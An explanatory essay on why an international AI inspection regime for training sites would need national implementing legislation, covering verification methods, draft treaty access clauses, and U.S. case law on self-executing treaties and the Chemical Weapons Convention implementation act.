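# From treaty to training site: the national law an international AI inspection would need

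## What is an AI inspection, and what stands between it and a training site?

An AI inspection is a visit by officials to a building that houses computers for artificial intelligence, to check whether the people using those computers follow agreed rules. The most important buildings to inspect are training sites, which are data centres, or parts of them, where a company trains a large AI model. Training means running a program on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, to adjust the model's internal numbers using enormous amounts of data. The company that trains the model is the developer. The operator, which may be a different company, runs the building day to day and controls entry.

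No international agreement that gives foreign or international inspectors access to training sites appears to be in force as of December 2026. Several detailed proposals would create one, and they borrow heavily from arms control. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a state-owned Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company. Most of the large training sites in the United States are also private property, so if the government agreed to inspections there, it would be promising access to buildings it does not own.

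### What inspectors would check

An inspector's simplest task is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors doing this at data centres and setting up security cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chip leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the same work adds checks for tampering and an audit of the site's security.

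A count is useful only if inspectors can compare it with a declaration. The most detailed model for such a declaration is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025). Each state would register the location, type and number of its chips, the connections between them and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The duty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit of measurement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

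Electricity use provides a second check. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. A meter can show whether chips are idle or busy, but it is much less useful for identifying what they are computing. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could defeat attempts to classify a chip's work from its power use alone.

Inspectors would therefore also want the site's logs, in which the operator records every job the chips have run. In a procedure called compute accounting, inspectors test these records by re-running a sample of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. They then subtract the chip-hours that the verified jobs explain from the total the site could have supplied. If the remainder is too small to hide a forbidden training run, the site passes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)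 proposes also using the power meters here, to give an independent estimate of the total that the declared jobs have to match.

The fourth object of inspection is the declared training run. Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetical steps a chip performs. Their draft bans new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and puts those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> under supervision. Before a supervised run starts, the state must report it and hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. On site, inspectors representing the United States and China check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list and then give written permission. Either country's inspectors can refuse permission. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

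The draft does not rely on occasional visits because a large site could pass the thresholds between them. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, while a site with 100,000 would reach the upper one in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. An inspector who arrived a day after the alarm would find the run finished and would have to reconstruct it from logs, meters and stored models.

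Violations are also harder to recognize than in older regimes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical inspector can often settle the matter by establishing whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which requires far more access to the developer's work than counting machines does.

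### Why proposals fall back on physical visits

In principle, chips could report on their own use and nobody would need to enter the building, but the technology is not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. They expect that a determined state could get around these three until research has made substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation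 and how loyal they are.

Estimates of the delay vary with the device. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate of two to five years for tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip. Harack and colleagues think that equipment placed elsewhere in the data centre, such as in the network, might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Until such devices are ready, physical access for inspectors can substitute for them. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they survey need years of research first, but that physical inspections could begin at once if states allowed them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives inspectors continuing physical access at the start, with the hope of fewer inspections once better chips exist.

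Some researchers would not rely mainly on visits. Harack and colleagues warn that verification by people is a security risk and potentially unreliable, and would not have an agreement rely on it alone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, working from a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, propose continuous remote monitoring as the main layer, with on-site inspection as a backup. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. This is evidence of what past negotiators chose, but it doesn't establish whether remote monitoring of chips would work against a state that wanted to cheat.

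Even a regime built on sensors requires physical access to the site. Someone must install the network taps and meters, and both sides must be confident that nobody has altered them. The two most advanced schemes that Harack and colleagues describe assume that each side has inspected all the hardware involved before continuous monitoring begins. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), classes data-centre inspections as "access-dependent", meaning they work only if the suspected nation agrees. Better technology would change how often inspectors come and how much they see, but they would still need a legal right to enter.

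### The legal terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A government signs it first, which usually shows only that it intends to move towards ratification, although a signatory should not undermine the treaty in the meantime. By ratifying the treaty, the state accepts it as binding. Ratification creates a duty towards other states, but it usually does not by itself give anyone the power to enter a private building.

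That power normally comes from implementing legislation, a national statute that turns the treaty's duties into powers and duties that domestic officials and courts can enforce. In a dualist system, such as the United Kingdom's, a treaty changes domestic law only when the legislature says so. The United States is a mixed case, because its courts apply some treaties directly but need a statute before they can apply others. Congress passed a statute for the chemical weapons ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, after the country had ratified the convention. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent for what an AI agreement would require of private industry.

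Two kinds of inspection recur in these treaties. A routine inspection goes to a declared site under a regular selection procedure and requires no suspicion of a breach. A challenge inspection follows a suspicion of a breach and may go to a site that the state never declared. The operator of a declared site can prepare for routine inspections, sometimes years ahead, but a challenge inspection leaves little time to prepare and may reach a company that has never dealt with an inspector.

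### The access clause in Article X

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains one of the clearest challenge inspection clauses for AI. In that 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would set up an international inspecting body, the ISIA, with an executive council. Article X of the draft sets out how a challenge inspection would work.

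The process starts with credible information about dangerous AI activities. A state may request an inspection, or the ISIA division that analyses incoming intelligence may raise the matter. The executive council weighs the information and can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the case. A majority of the council must approve an inspection, so a state on the council cannot block a visit to its own territory by its vote alone.

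Once the ISIA calls the inspection, the host state has 24 hours to grant access. During that time, others may keep the site under surveillance, and officials of the ISIA or of a signatory state may inspect people and vehicles that leave. The inspection team consists of ISIA officials whom both the inspected state and the requesting state have approved. The ISIA works with the parties to keep lists of approved officials, which should prevent a dispute over names from using up the 24 hours. The article does not specify who gives the second approval when the council acts on the ISIA's own analysis rather than a state's request. A state does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory, though the council can change this limit by majority vote. Inspectors must protect the state's sensitive information and pass on to the council only what is relevant to the treaty.

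Article X requires access to be provided by "the nation in which the site is present", so the duty falls on the state and not on the operator of a private training site. The operator could refuse entry without breaking any rule in the article, but the state would be in breach once the 24 hours had passed. The article does not set out how the state is to obtain the operator's compliance. Nor does it set out the legal basis for checks at the gate, where a foreign official needs some authority under local law to stop an employee's car.

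The omission stands out because the same article sets only a deadline for entry to a building but is quite specific about domestic law on whistleblowers. States must prohibit retaliation against them, treat non-disclosure agreements that would silence them as void, and set up national reporting channels that connect with those of the ISIA.

### The MIRI agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues use nearly the same challenge clause, with the 24 hours, the jointly approved inspectors and the limit of 20 a year. The main change is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that begins with two members, the United States and China. Either country can therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues defend this structure as a reflection of where power over AI lies, and it may be the only one that both governments would accept.

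The history of challenge inspections suggests how the veto could weaken inspections. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to request them when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that an anomaly in the monitoring data start an inspection automatically, so that no state has to request it. The MIRI draft instead compensates for the veto by having the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with its own intelligence services. The agreement's technical body would have to give both countries everything it receives or produces.

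It also relies far more on standing access than on sudden visits. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must move all its larger chip clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. During the move, states must give inspectors timely access to facilities, transport hubs and records. Afterward, states accept continuous on-site verification, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and the re-running of declared jobs. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Sensitive facilities, such as military ones, may get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

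Under this design, large data centres could remain where they are and in private hands, but their operators would have to host foreign officials permanently, rather than only for rare emergency visits. This increases the need for domestic law, which the draft meets only in part. Its one detailed clause on national implementation, Article IX, requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency, impose penalties and enact or amend statutes where the penalties need them. But Article IX concerns the agreement's limits on AI research. For chips and training runs, the draft gives states general duties to prohibit and prevent violations and to provide access, but does not list the powers that a national statute must contain.

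In their commentary on the draft, Scher and colleagues do point to models in American law. Besides the 1998 chemical weapons statute, they mention the two resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the federal inspectors a slaughterhouse must have in order to operate. These two examples show that a private business can work under constant official observation. But the inspectors are national officials acting under national statutes, in industries that had long been regulated, so the examples are weaker precedents for admitting an inspector from a rival power.

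### What the verification papers leave to national law

The technical literature mostly assumes that the state already controls its companies. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will and a major role for governments in AI development, and they treat a well-resourced state as the party likely to cheat. Baker and colleagues call the party that must demonstrate compliance the "Prover". It may be a government, which they suppose could constrain the private companies on its territory as part of the agreement. They examine how verification would work, but not which organisations should carry it out or how to penalise violations. Harack and colleagues also exclude most forms of enforcement.

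These limits are sensible for research on chips and cryptography, but the papers' feasibility estimates therefore omit the time a legislature needs to pass a statute or a judge needs to issue an order. When Harack and colleagues call a rule verifiable after five years of serious effort, they mean mainly effort on research, hardware and state policy on verification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues come closest to covering these legal steps when they list how to put access provisions into operation among the work still to do.

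### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are discussing AI risk more than they did a year ago, but public accounts of their talks don't mention inspections of training sites. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to draw up, within twelve months, common principles for managing AI risks, open to all countries and subject to "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be responsible for the follow-up. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI,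 but its task is to give governments evidence.

The industry is divided over the pace of AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for it to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favour pressing ahead. The same month Donald Trump brought together technology executives, who adopted a voluntary code. The code rests mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Digi24 expects an international framework to be hard to achieve because the United States and China are competing for supremacy in AI.

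At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a separate intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI (Reuters, via Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet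 Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to their agreement, which gives a sense of how far off inspections are. The second stage includes secure communication channels between senior officials, confidential disclosure of data-centre locations, and advance notice of major training runs. In the third stage, the two governments test ways of verifying chip use, and the full agreement, with its inspectors, comes in the fourth. The warning channel matches the secure channels of the second stage, but there is no sign of the disclosures in the reports of the talks.

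### From a council's vote to an open door

Suppose the United States had ratified an agreement of this kind and the council called for an inspection of a private data centre in Texas. Congress would need to have passed a statute that requires the operator to admit the inspectors and gives officials the power to bring them in. If the operator still objected, those officials might have to persuade a court to authorise entry after the 24 hours had already started. A federal agency would have to receive the inspectors, escort them and protect the secrets they might see. It would need staff and an appropriation, the law that lets it spend public money. Even a willing operator would have to be able to give the inspectors the right access, in a building where the chips, the data and the model may belong to different companies.

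## Why does ratifying a treaty not authorise entry?

Once the United States ratifies an inspection agreement, it owes other countries access to the data centre in Texas. That obligation does not settle whether the data centre's owner owes an inspector anything. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main body of rules on making and applying treaties, describes ratification as an act "on the international plane", that is, between states. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a written agreement.

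### A duty between states

Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention*, a treaty in force binds "the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. The parties are states, so when a company turns inspectors away, the state, not the company, has broken the treaty.

Under Article 27, a state may not use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty, apart from a narrow exception about who had the power to conclude it. The United States, for example, could not defend itself by pointing out that Congress had never passed the necessary statute or that a judge had refused an order. But Article 27 only limits the excuses one state may offer another. It does not repeal national law, so an operator can still refuse inspectors entry if that law allows it.

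Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaches a treaty must end the breach and repair the harm. Other states can press their claims through diplomacy or the treaty's procedures, or respond with lawful countermeasures, such as suspending some of their own obligations. None of this gives anyone a right to enter the building. Foreign officials may exercise power on a state's territory only with that state's consent, and an inspector who entered after a refusal would probably also be breaking local law.

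When a state ratifies a treaty, it consents to the inspectors' presence in the country, which makes that presence lawful as between governments. Ratification does not supply the property owner's consent or a legal order that replaces it. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996), an article by a government arms-control lawyer writing under a pseudonym, describes how state consent works for chemical inspections. A member state may refuse individual inspectors, but it cannot bar the inspectorate from its territory. In a state outside the convention, inspectors have no right of access without express consent.

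### When a treaty is already American law

In a dualist system, ratification alone would not bind the operator. In the United States, however, the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution lists treaties, alongside the Constitution and federal statutes, as the supreme law of the land. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the access clause became binding on the operator on the day of ratification. The success of that argument depends on whether the treaty is self-executing, meaning that courts can apply it without a further statute.

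The test dates from *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land in West Florida. The claimant relied on a Spanish grant and on an 1819 treaty, which provided that grants made by the Spanish king before a certain date "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, asked whether those words acted directly on the grants or promised that the United States would pass laws confirming them. He read them as a promise, which only the legislature could carry out. He wrote that the treaty would have taken effect by itself if it had declared the grants "hereby confirmed". Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the court held the treaty self-executing after examining the Spanish text of the same article, which indicated that the treaty itself confirmed the grants.

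The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín, and owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. Texas law barred Medellín's claim because he had raised it too late. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum directing state courts to give effect to the ruling.

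Medellín lost, and Texas executed him that August. Nobody disputed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally. But Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute implementing it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and the Senate approved it on those terms. Roberts read the UN Charter's wording, that each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions, as a commitment to future action by the political branches. He also noted that the Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. That veto would have no effect if ICJ judgments automatically bound American courts.

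An access clause like the one in Article X would probably fail this test. In it, the host state promises to act, so a court applying Marshall's distinction would probably classify it with the land grants that "shall be" confirmed.

Some judges and scholars think *Medellín* makes it too hard for a treaty to take effect without a statute. Justice Stephen Breyer, in a dissent joined by two other justices, objected to requiring clear language on self-execution in the treaty's text and preferred to weigh several factors in context. One practical argument for his view is that negotiators from dozens of countries, some of which always legislate separately, have little reason to spell out a treaty's effect in American courts. Breyer also worried about some 70 other treaties with similar clauses on ICJ disputes. Other critics rely on the text of the Supremacy Clause, which refers to all treaties and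 makes no exception for those that need a statute. Ted Cruz, who had argued the case for Texas, responded to one such critic in *Medellin v. Texas*, an online debate hosted by the Federalist Society. He said the distinction between treaties that need a statute and those that don't is at least 200 years old, and that abandoning it would mean discarding centuries of precedent.

The critics have a serious argument about the constitutional text, but winning it would not be enough to give an inspector the right to enter. *International Law at a Crossroads*, which proposes ways to strengthen the enforcement of treaties in American courts, distinguishes between whether a treaty creates a domestic legal obligation without a statute, whether it gives individuals rights, and whether it allows them to sue. A court could accept that Article X was federal law and still find that it binds only the government,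 imposing no duty on an operator and giving an inspector no right to sue.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest American precedent for international inspection of private industry. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court majority described it as "not self-executing". The convention creates obligations only for the states that joined it, and it requires each to adopt the necessary measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes", including criminal laws that bind people and companies. The United States ratified it in 1997, a year before Congress passed the implementation act. During that year the country had international obligations, but no court could have enforced them against a chemical company under the convention alone.

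The case also shows how American courts may read such a statute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered her best friend's child. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

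The act's definition of a chemical weapon closely followed the treaty's and, read literally, covered what Bond had done, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision against her. Roberts wrote that courts should not read a federal statute as covering purely local crimes, which states traditionally punish, unless Congress has clearly indicated that it meant to cover them. He found no such indication, and remarked that the government's reading would make it a federal offence to poison goldfish with vinegar. Congress therefore could not assume that a statute copying an AI treaty's broadest definitions would apply as broadly as the treaty. If it wanted to cover a cluster of just over 16 H100 chips in a university basement, it would be safer to say so explicitly.

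The majority in *Bond* did not decide whether a treaty lets Congress legislate beyond its other powers. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the court had held that if a treaty is valid, so is a statute that is a necessary and proper means of carrying it out. Bond argued that this would let the federal government escape the usual limits on its power by signing a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, three concurring justices would have held that the treaty power did not authorise the prosecution. An AI statute would be less exposed to this argument than the charge against Bond, because Congress can also regulate interstate commerce, and large data centres buy chips and sell computing across state lines. In Bond's case, the government had given up any reliance on the commerce power.

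### When the inspecting body makes a new decision

Even a treaty with a good implementing statute can face problems when its members make further decisions. Technology changes quickly, so an AI agreement would probably need an international body that can revise the rules. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) shows how an American court may treat such revisions.

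The dispute concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, banned its production and consumption in developed countries from 2005, but allowed the parties to agree on exemptions for critical uses. In March 2004 they granted the United States exemptions for 8,942 metric tons across sixteen categories. Up to 7,659 tons could come from new production and consumption, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties had also decided to permit new production only if existing stocks were insufficient.

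The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule allowing the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA should have reduced the amount to account for existing stocks and that the rule therefore violated the parties' decisions. The case looked promising because Congress had written the Protocol into the Clean Air Act and had let the EPA grant exemptions only to the extent "consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

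The court rejected the claim. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the parties' later decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, he wrote, Congress would either have delegated lawmaking to an international body or have allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. To avoid both problems, he read the decisions as political commitments to be enforced through negotiation. He compared them to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour agreed by representatives of the United States, France and Germany after the three countries had ratified a treaty to conserve fossil fuel. Nobody would think that the limit applied to American drivers.

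Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary published a week later, noted that readers seemed especially interested in these constitutional remarks. The remarks are important, but the court did not rule that every such delegation is unconstitutional. In a concurring opinion, Judge Harry Edwards called the holding "precise and limited". He stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the Protocol and did not interpret ambiguous terms. He also left open whether American courts must follow an international tribunal whose judgments the United States has agreed to accept. Two years later, in *Medellín*, the Supreme Court held that the treaties at issue did not by themselves make ICJ judgments binding in American courts, but it accepted that a differently worded treaty could give a tribunal's judgments domestic effect.

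The same reasoning would probably apply to AI. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, Congress wrote that figure into a statute, and the international body then lowered it to 10<sup>23</sup>. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would still comply with American law. If the government allowed the run, the United States would breach the agreement, but no court could stop the developer based on the body's decision alone. A statute that merely required an agency to act consistently with the agreement might not solve the problem, since the Clean Air Act contained much the same requirement.

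Congress could write the statute to cover future changes. It partly did this for ozone by defining the Montreal Protocol to include later "adjustments", which need no new ratification. Both sides in the methyl bromide case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to decide whether this definition was constitutional. Congress did not rely on the definition alone after the parties adjusted the Protocol in 1997 to phase out methyl bromide. It passed an amendment that required the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and forbade a stricter one.

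A safer option would be for Congress to let an American agency set the threshold by regulation, within limits Congress sets, and to require the agency to consider the international body's decisions. The rule would then come from American officials under an American statute. But rulemaking takes time. The EPA issued its final rule about nine months after the parties' decision on exemptions, and a large site could complete a forbidden training run within hours.

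An order to visit a particular building raises a similar difficulty because, as with the ICJ's judgment in Medellín's case, an international body would be telling a state to do a specific thing. Roberts noted in Medellín v. Texas that American courts generally do not enforce even ordinary foreign judgments that order a private party to act rather than pay money. Congress could avoid the difficulty by passing a statute that imposes a duty on the operator when the inspecting body makes a request. The operator's obligation would then come from Congress, although the executive council would decide when to ask for a visit.

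### Could negotiators make the treaty self-executing?

The best counterargument is that negotiators could write a better access clause. *Medellín* allows this. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that if the president wants a treaty to have domestic effect, the president can ensure that it contains language plainly saying so. Courts do not require specific wording. An AI treaty could therefore state that operators of declared sites must admit inspectors, and that this duty becomes federal law upon ratification.

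This would have advantages. The duty to admit inspectors would no longer depend on a separate statute, so there would be no gap like the one between 1997 and 1998. The clause would override conflicting state law, such as a Texas trespass rule, and conflicting earlier federal statutes. The House of Representatives would not vote on it, since the Constitution requires approval only from two-thirds of the senators present, as the Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* explains.

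But Congress would still have much to do. The Constitution allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law, so both houses would have to fund the agency that escorts the inspectors. Lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. Without a criminal statute, the government could ask a court to order the operator to open the doors and to punish defiance. This could work, but the lawsuit would have to fit within the 24 hours that Article X allows. Later decisions by the international body would raise the problem of the methyl bromide case again unless the treaty gave them domestic effect too. Giving them that effect would invite the constitutional challenge Randolph avoided. Congress could also override the clause domestically at any time by passing a conflicting statute, though the international duty would continue.

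A treaty also cannot remove constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the military could not court-martial civilian dependents of soldiers abroad for capital crimes in peacetime. The government had relied in part on an agreement with Britain that gave American military courts jurisdiction. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, joined by three other justices, rejected the idea that an agreement with a foreign country could free the government from constitutional limits. Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power* links this passage to a controversy over *Missouri v. Holland*, in which some of the court's language had seemed to suggest that treaties faced fewer limits than statutes. That fear had led to a failed attempt in the 1950s to amend the Constitution. Black's opinion lacked a majority, but the majority in *Medellín* also treated self-executing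 treaties as subject to the Constitution's other restraints. An operator would therefore keep its Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches, however the treaty was drafted.

Direct effect would also make an AI treaty harder to pass, since senators would be voting on immediate legal duties for American companies. The Senate might approve the treaty only on the understanding that it was not self-executing, which would defeat the purpose of the clause. A two-thirds majority is hard to reach even for agreements with broad support. In September 1996 the Clinton administration withdrew the chemical weapons treaty from the Senate because it lacked the votes, although presidents of both parties had supported it and, according to the Federalist Society article, people had long expected approval to be almost a formality. Supporters of an AI treaty would still need the House to approve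 money and criminal penalties. In most circumstances, they would probably do better to ask Congress for a complete statute.

### Agreements that are not treaties in American law

In American constitutional law, a "treaty" is an international agreement approved by a two-thirds vote of the Senate, which is a narrower meaning than the word has in international law. The United States also makes many other international agreements, which can be just as binding towards other countries but differ from treaties in what the president can do with them at home.

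Both houses of Congress approve some agreements through ordinary legislation, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement. The advantage for AI inspections is that a single bill could approve the agreement, oblige operators to admit inspectors, create penalties and authorise an agency to act. The bill would need only a simple majority in each house to pass, although most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Arms control agreements have usually gone to the Senate as treaties, but in 1972 both houses approved an interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missiles.

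The president can also make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress. This would be the quickest way to reach a deal with China, but it would be a weak basis for entering private property. In *Medellín*, the Bush administration argued that the president could give the ICJ's judgment domestic effect by memorandum. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Congress is responsible for turning a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. A president who attempts it alone acts against the understanding on which the Senate approved the treaty, and presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress.

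Executive agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or foreign nationals are an exception. The Supreme Court has upheld these because presidents have made them for over 200 years and Congress has accepted the practice. No comparable tradition exists for letting foreign inspectors into private buildings. The president has more freedom over the executive branch's own conduct. In the methyl bromide case, the D.C. Circuit emphasised that its ruling did not stop the executive from agreeing to limit its own behaviour, within existing statutes and treaties. A president could therefore probably agree to share information, or to let Chinese experts visit a government-owned supercomputer if existing law allowed it. The communication channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 seems to be this kind of agreement, since it does not require any company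 to let anyone onto its premises.

### May foreign inspectors exercise American power?

Some opponents of the chemical weapons treaty argued that a statute could not authorise the inspections, because the inspectors would not be American officials. The law professor John Yoo made this argument while the Senate was considering the treaty, and Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, endorsed it in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The argument relies on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which sets out how the federal government appoints its officers. Yoo held that the clause is meant to keep everyone who exercises federal power ultimately accountable to the American people. He argued that employees of an international organisation are not accountable in this way, so they could not carry out inspections under federal law. Pilon added that the people had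 never given Congress the power to hand its powers to foreign officials.

Yoo also suggested that Congress could require a federal judicial officer to issue a warrant before an inspection team searched a facility, so that an accountable American official would decide whether to use the government's power. The pseudonymous lawyer in the Federalist Society article, who argued that inspectors become officers of the United States once they decide what to search and then search it, reached a similar conclusion. A bill then before Congress provided for warrants but did not make them mandatory. A mandatory warrant from a neutral American magistrate might answer the objection, and the lawyer considered the constitutional problems "ultimately surmountable".

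Pilon was less optimistic, arguing that the remedy would force a choice between an unconstitutional inspection and an ineffective one. A magistrate who can grant a warrant can also refuse it, and if other countries adopted the same safeguard, American inspectors would face it abroad. This is a reasonable concern about challenge inspections, where a refusal or a delay of a few days could give a violator time to hide the evidence. It is less persuasive for routine inspections of declared sites, where officials can prepare the legal basis in advance.

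Supporters of the treaty had other answers. Pilon quotes a 1994 paper by Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman, in which Kellman argued that courts would tolerate more intrusive inspections when the main purpose was to verify compliance rather than to punish anyone. Tanzman proposed that Congress forbid courts to block inspections and let companies claim damages afterwards. Pilon replied that paying for a violation of a right does not make it lawful. But Kellman's and Tanzman's arguments mainly concern the law of searches and don't explain why a foreign official may exercise federal power at all.

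A more direct answer is to divide the work so that American officials decide on entry, obtain any necessary court order and deal with an operator who resists, while the international inspectors observe, measure and report. On this view, an inspector who counts chips in a building that an American official has opened is not exercising the power of the United States. The justices in *Bond* mentioned that the convention requires its members to submit to international inspection, but they did not settle this question, because the case concerned a criminal charge and nobody had asked them to rule on the inspectors' powers.

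Some AI proposals would give inspectors more power than this answer allows. The MIRI agreement, for instance, lets Chinese inspectors veto a supervised training run in the United States. If American law gave effect to that veto, a Chinese official would decide whether an American company could use its own computers. That is much closer to governing than counting chips is, so Yoo's objection would be stronger. Congress could reserve the final decision for an American official who had to consider the Chinese inspectors' view, but then China's refusal would no longer stop a run automatically. The gate checks in Article X would be easier to fix, because the article would let the United States assign its own officers to do them.

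## What must a national statute provide?

If American officials are to give foreign inspectors access to a data centre to count and measure what is inside, a law must authorise both groups to do their jobs and require the company to cooperate. For chemical plants, that law is the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Many of its clauses would work for AI with modest changes, but others would cause problems, especially those that keep research data from inspectors, stop samples from leaving the country and let the president refuse an inspection.

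### Three years from ratification to inspection

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993. The Senate approved it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), and the United States ratified it the next day. It entered into force on 29 April. Members had until mid-1997 to send their first declarations of chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspecting body in The Hague. The United States had no industry declaration to send, because no law yet required its companies to report.

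The Senate passed an implementing bill unanimously that May. The House added a provision just before recess, and the bill died without a Senate vote on the change (Amy Smithson, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). Congress revived the text by putting it in a large spending bill, which became law on 21 October 1998. President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies on 25 June 1999 to write the detailed regulations. The Commerce Department published its rules in the Federal Register on 30 December 1999, citing the Act as the law that lets the government demand declarations and access from private companies.

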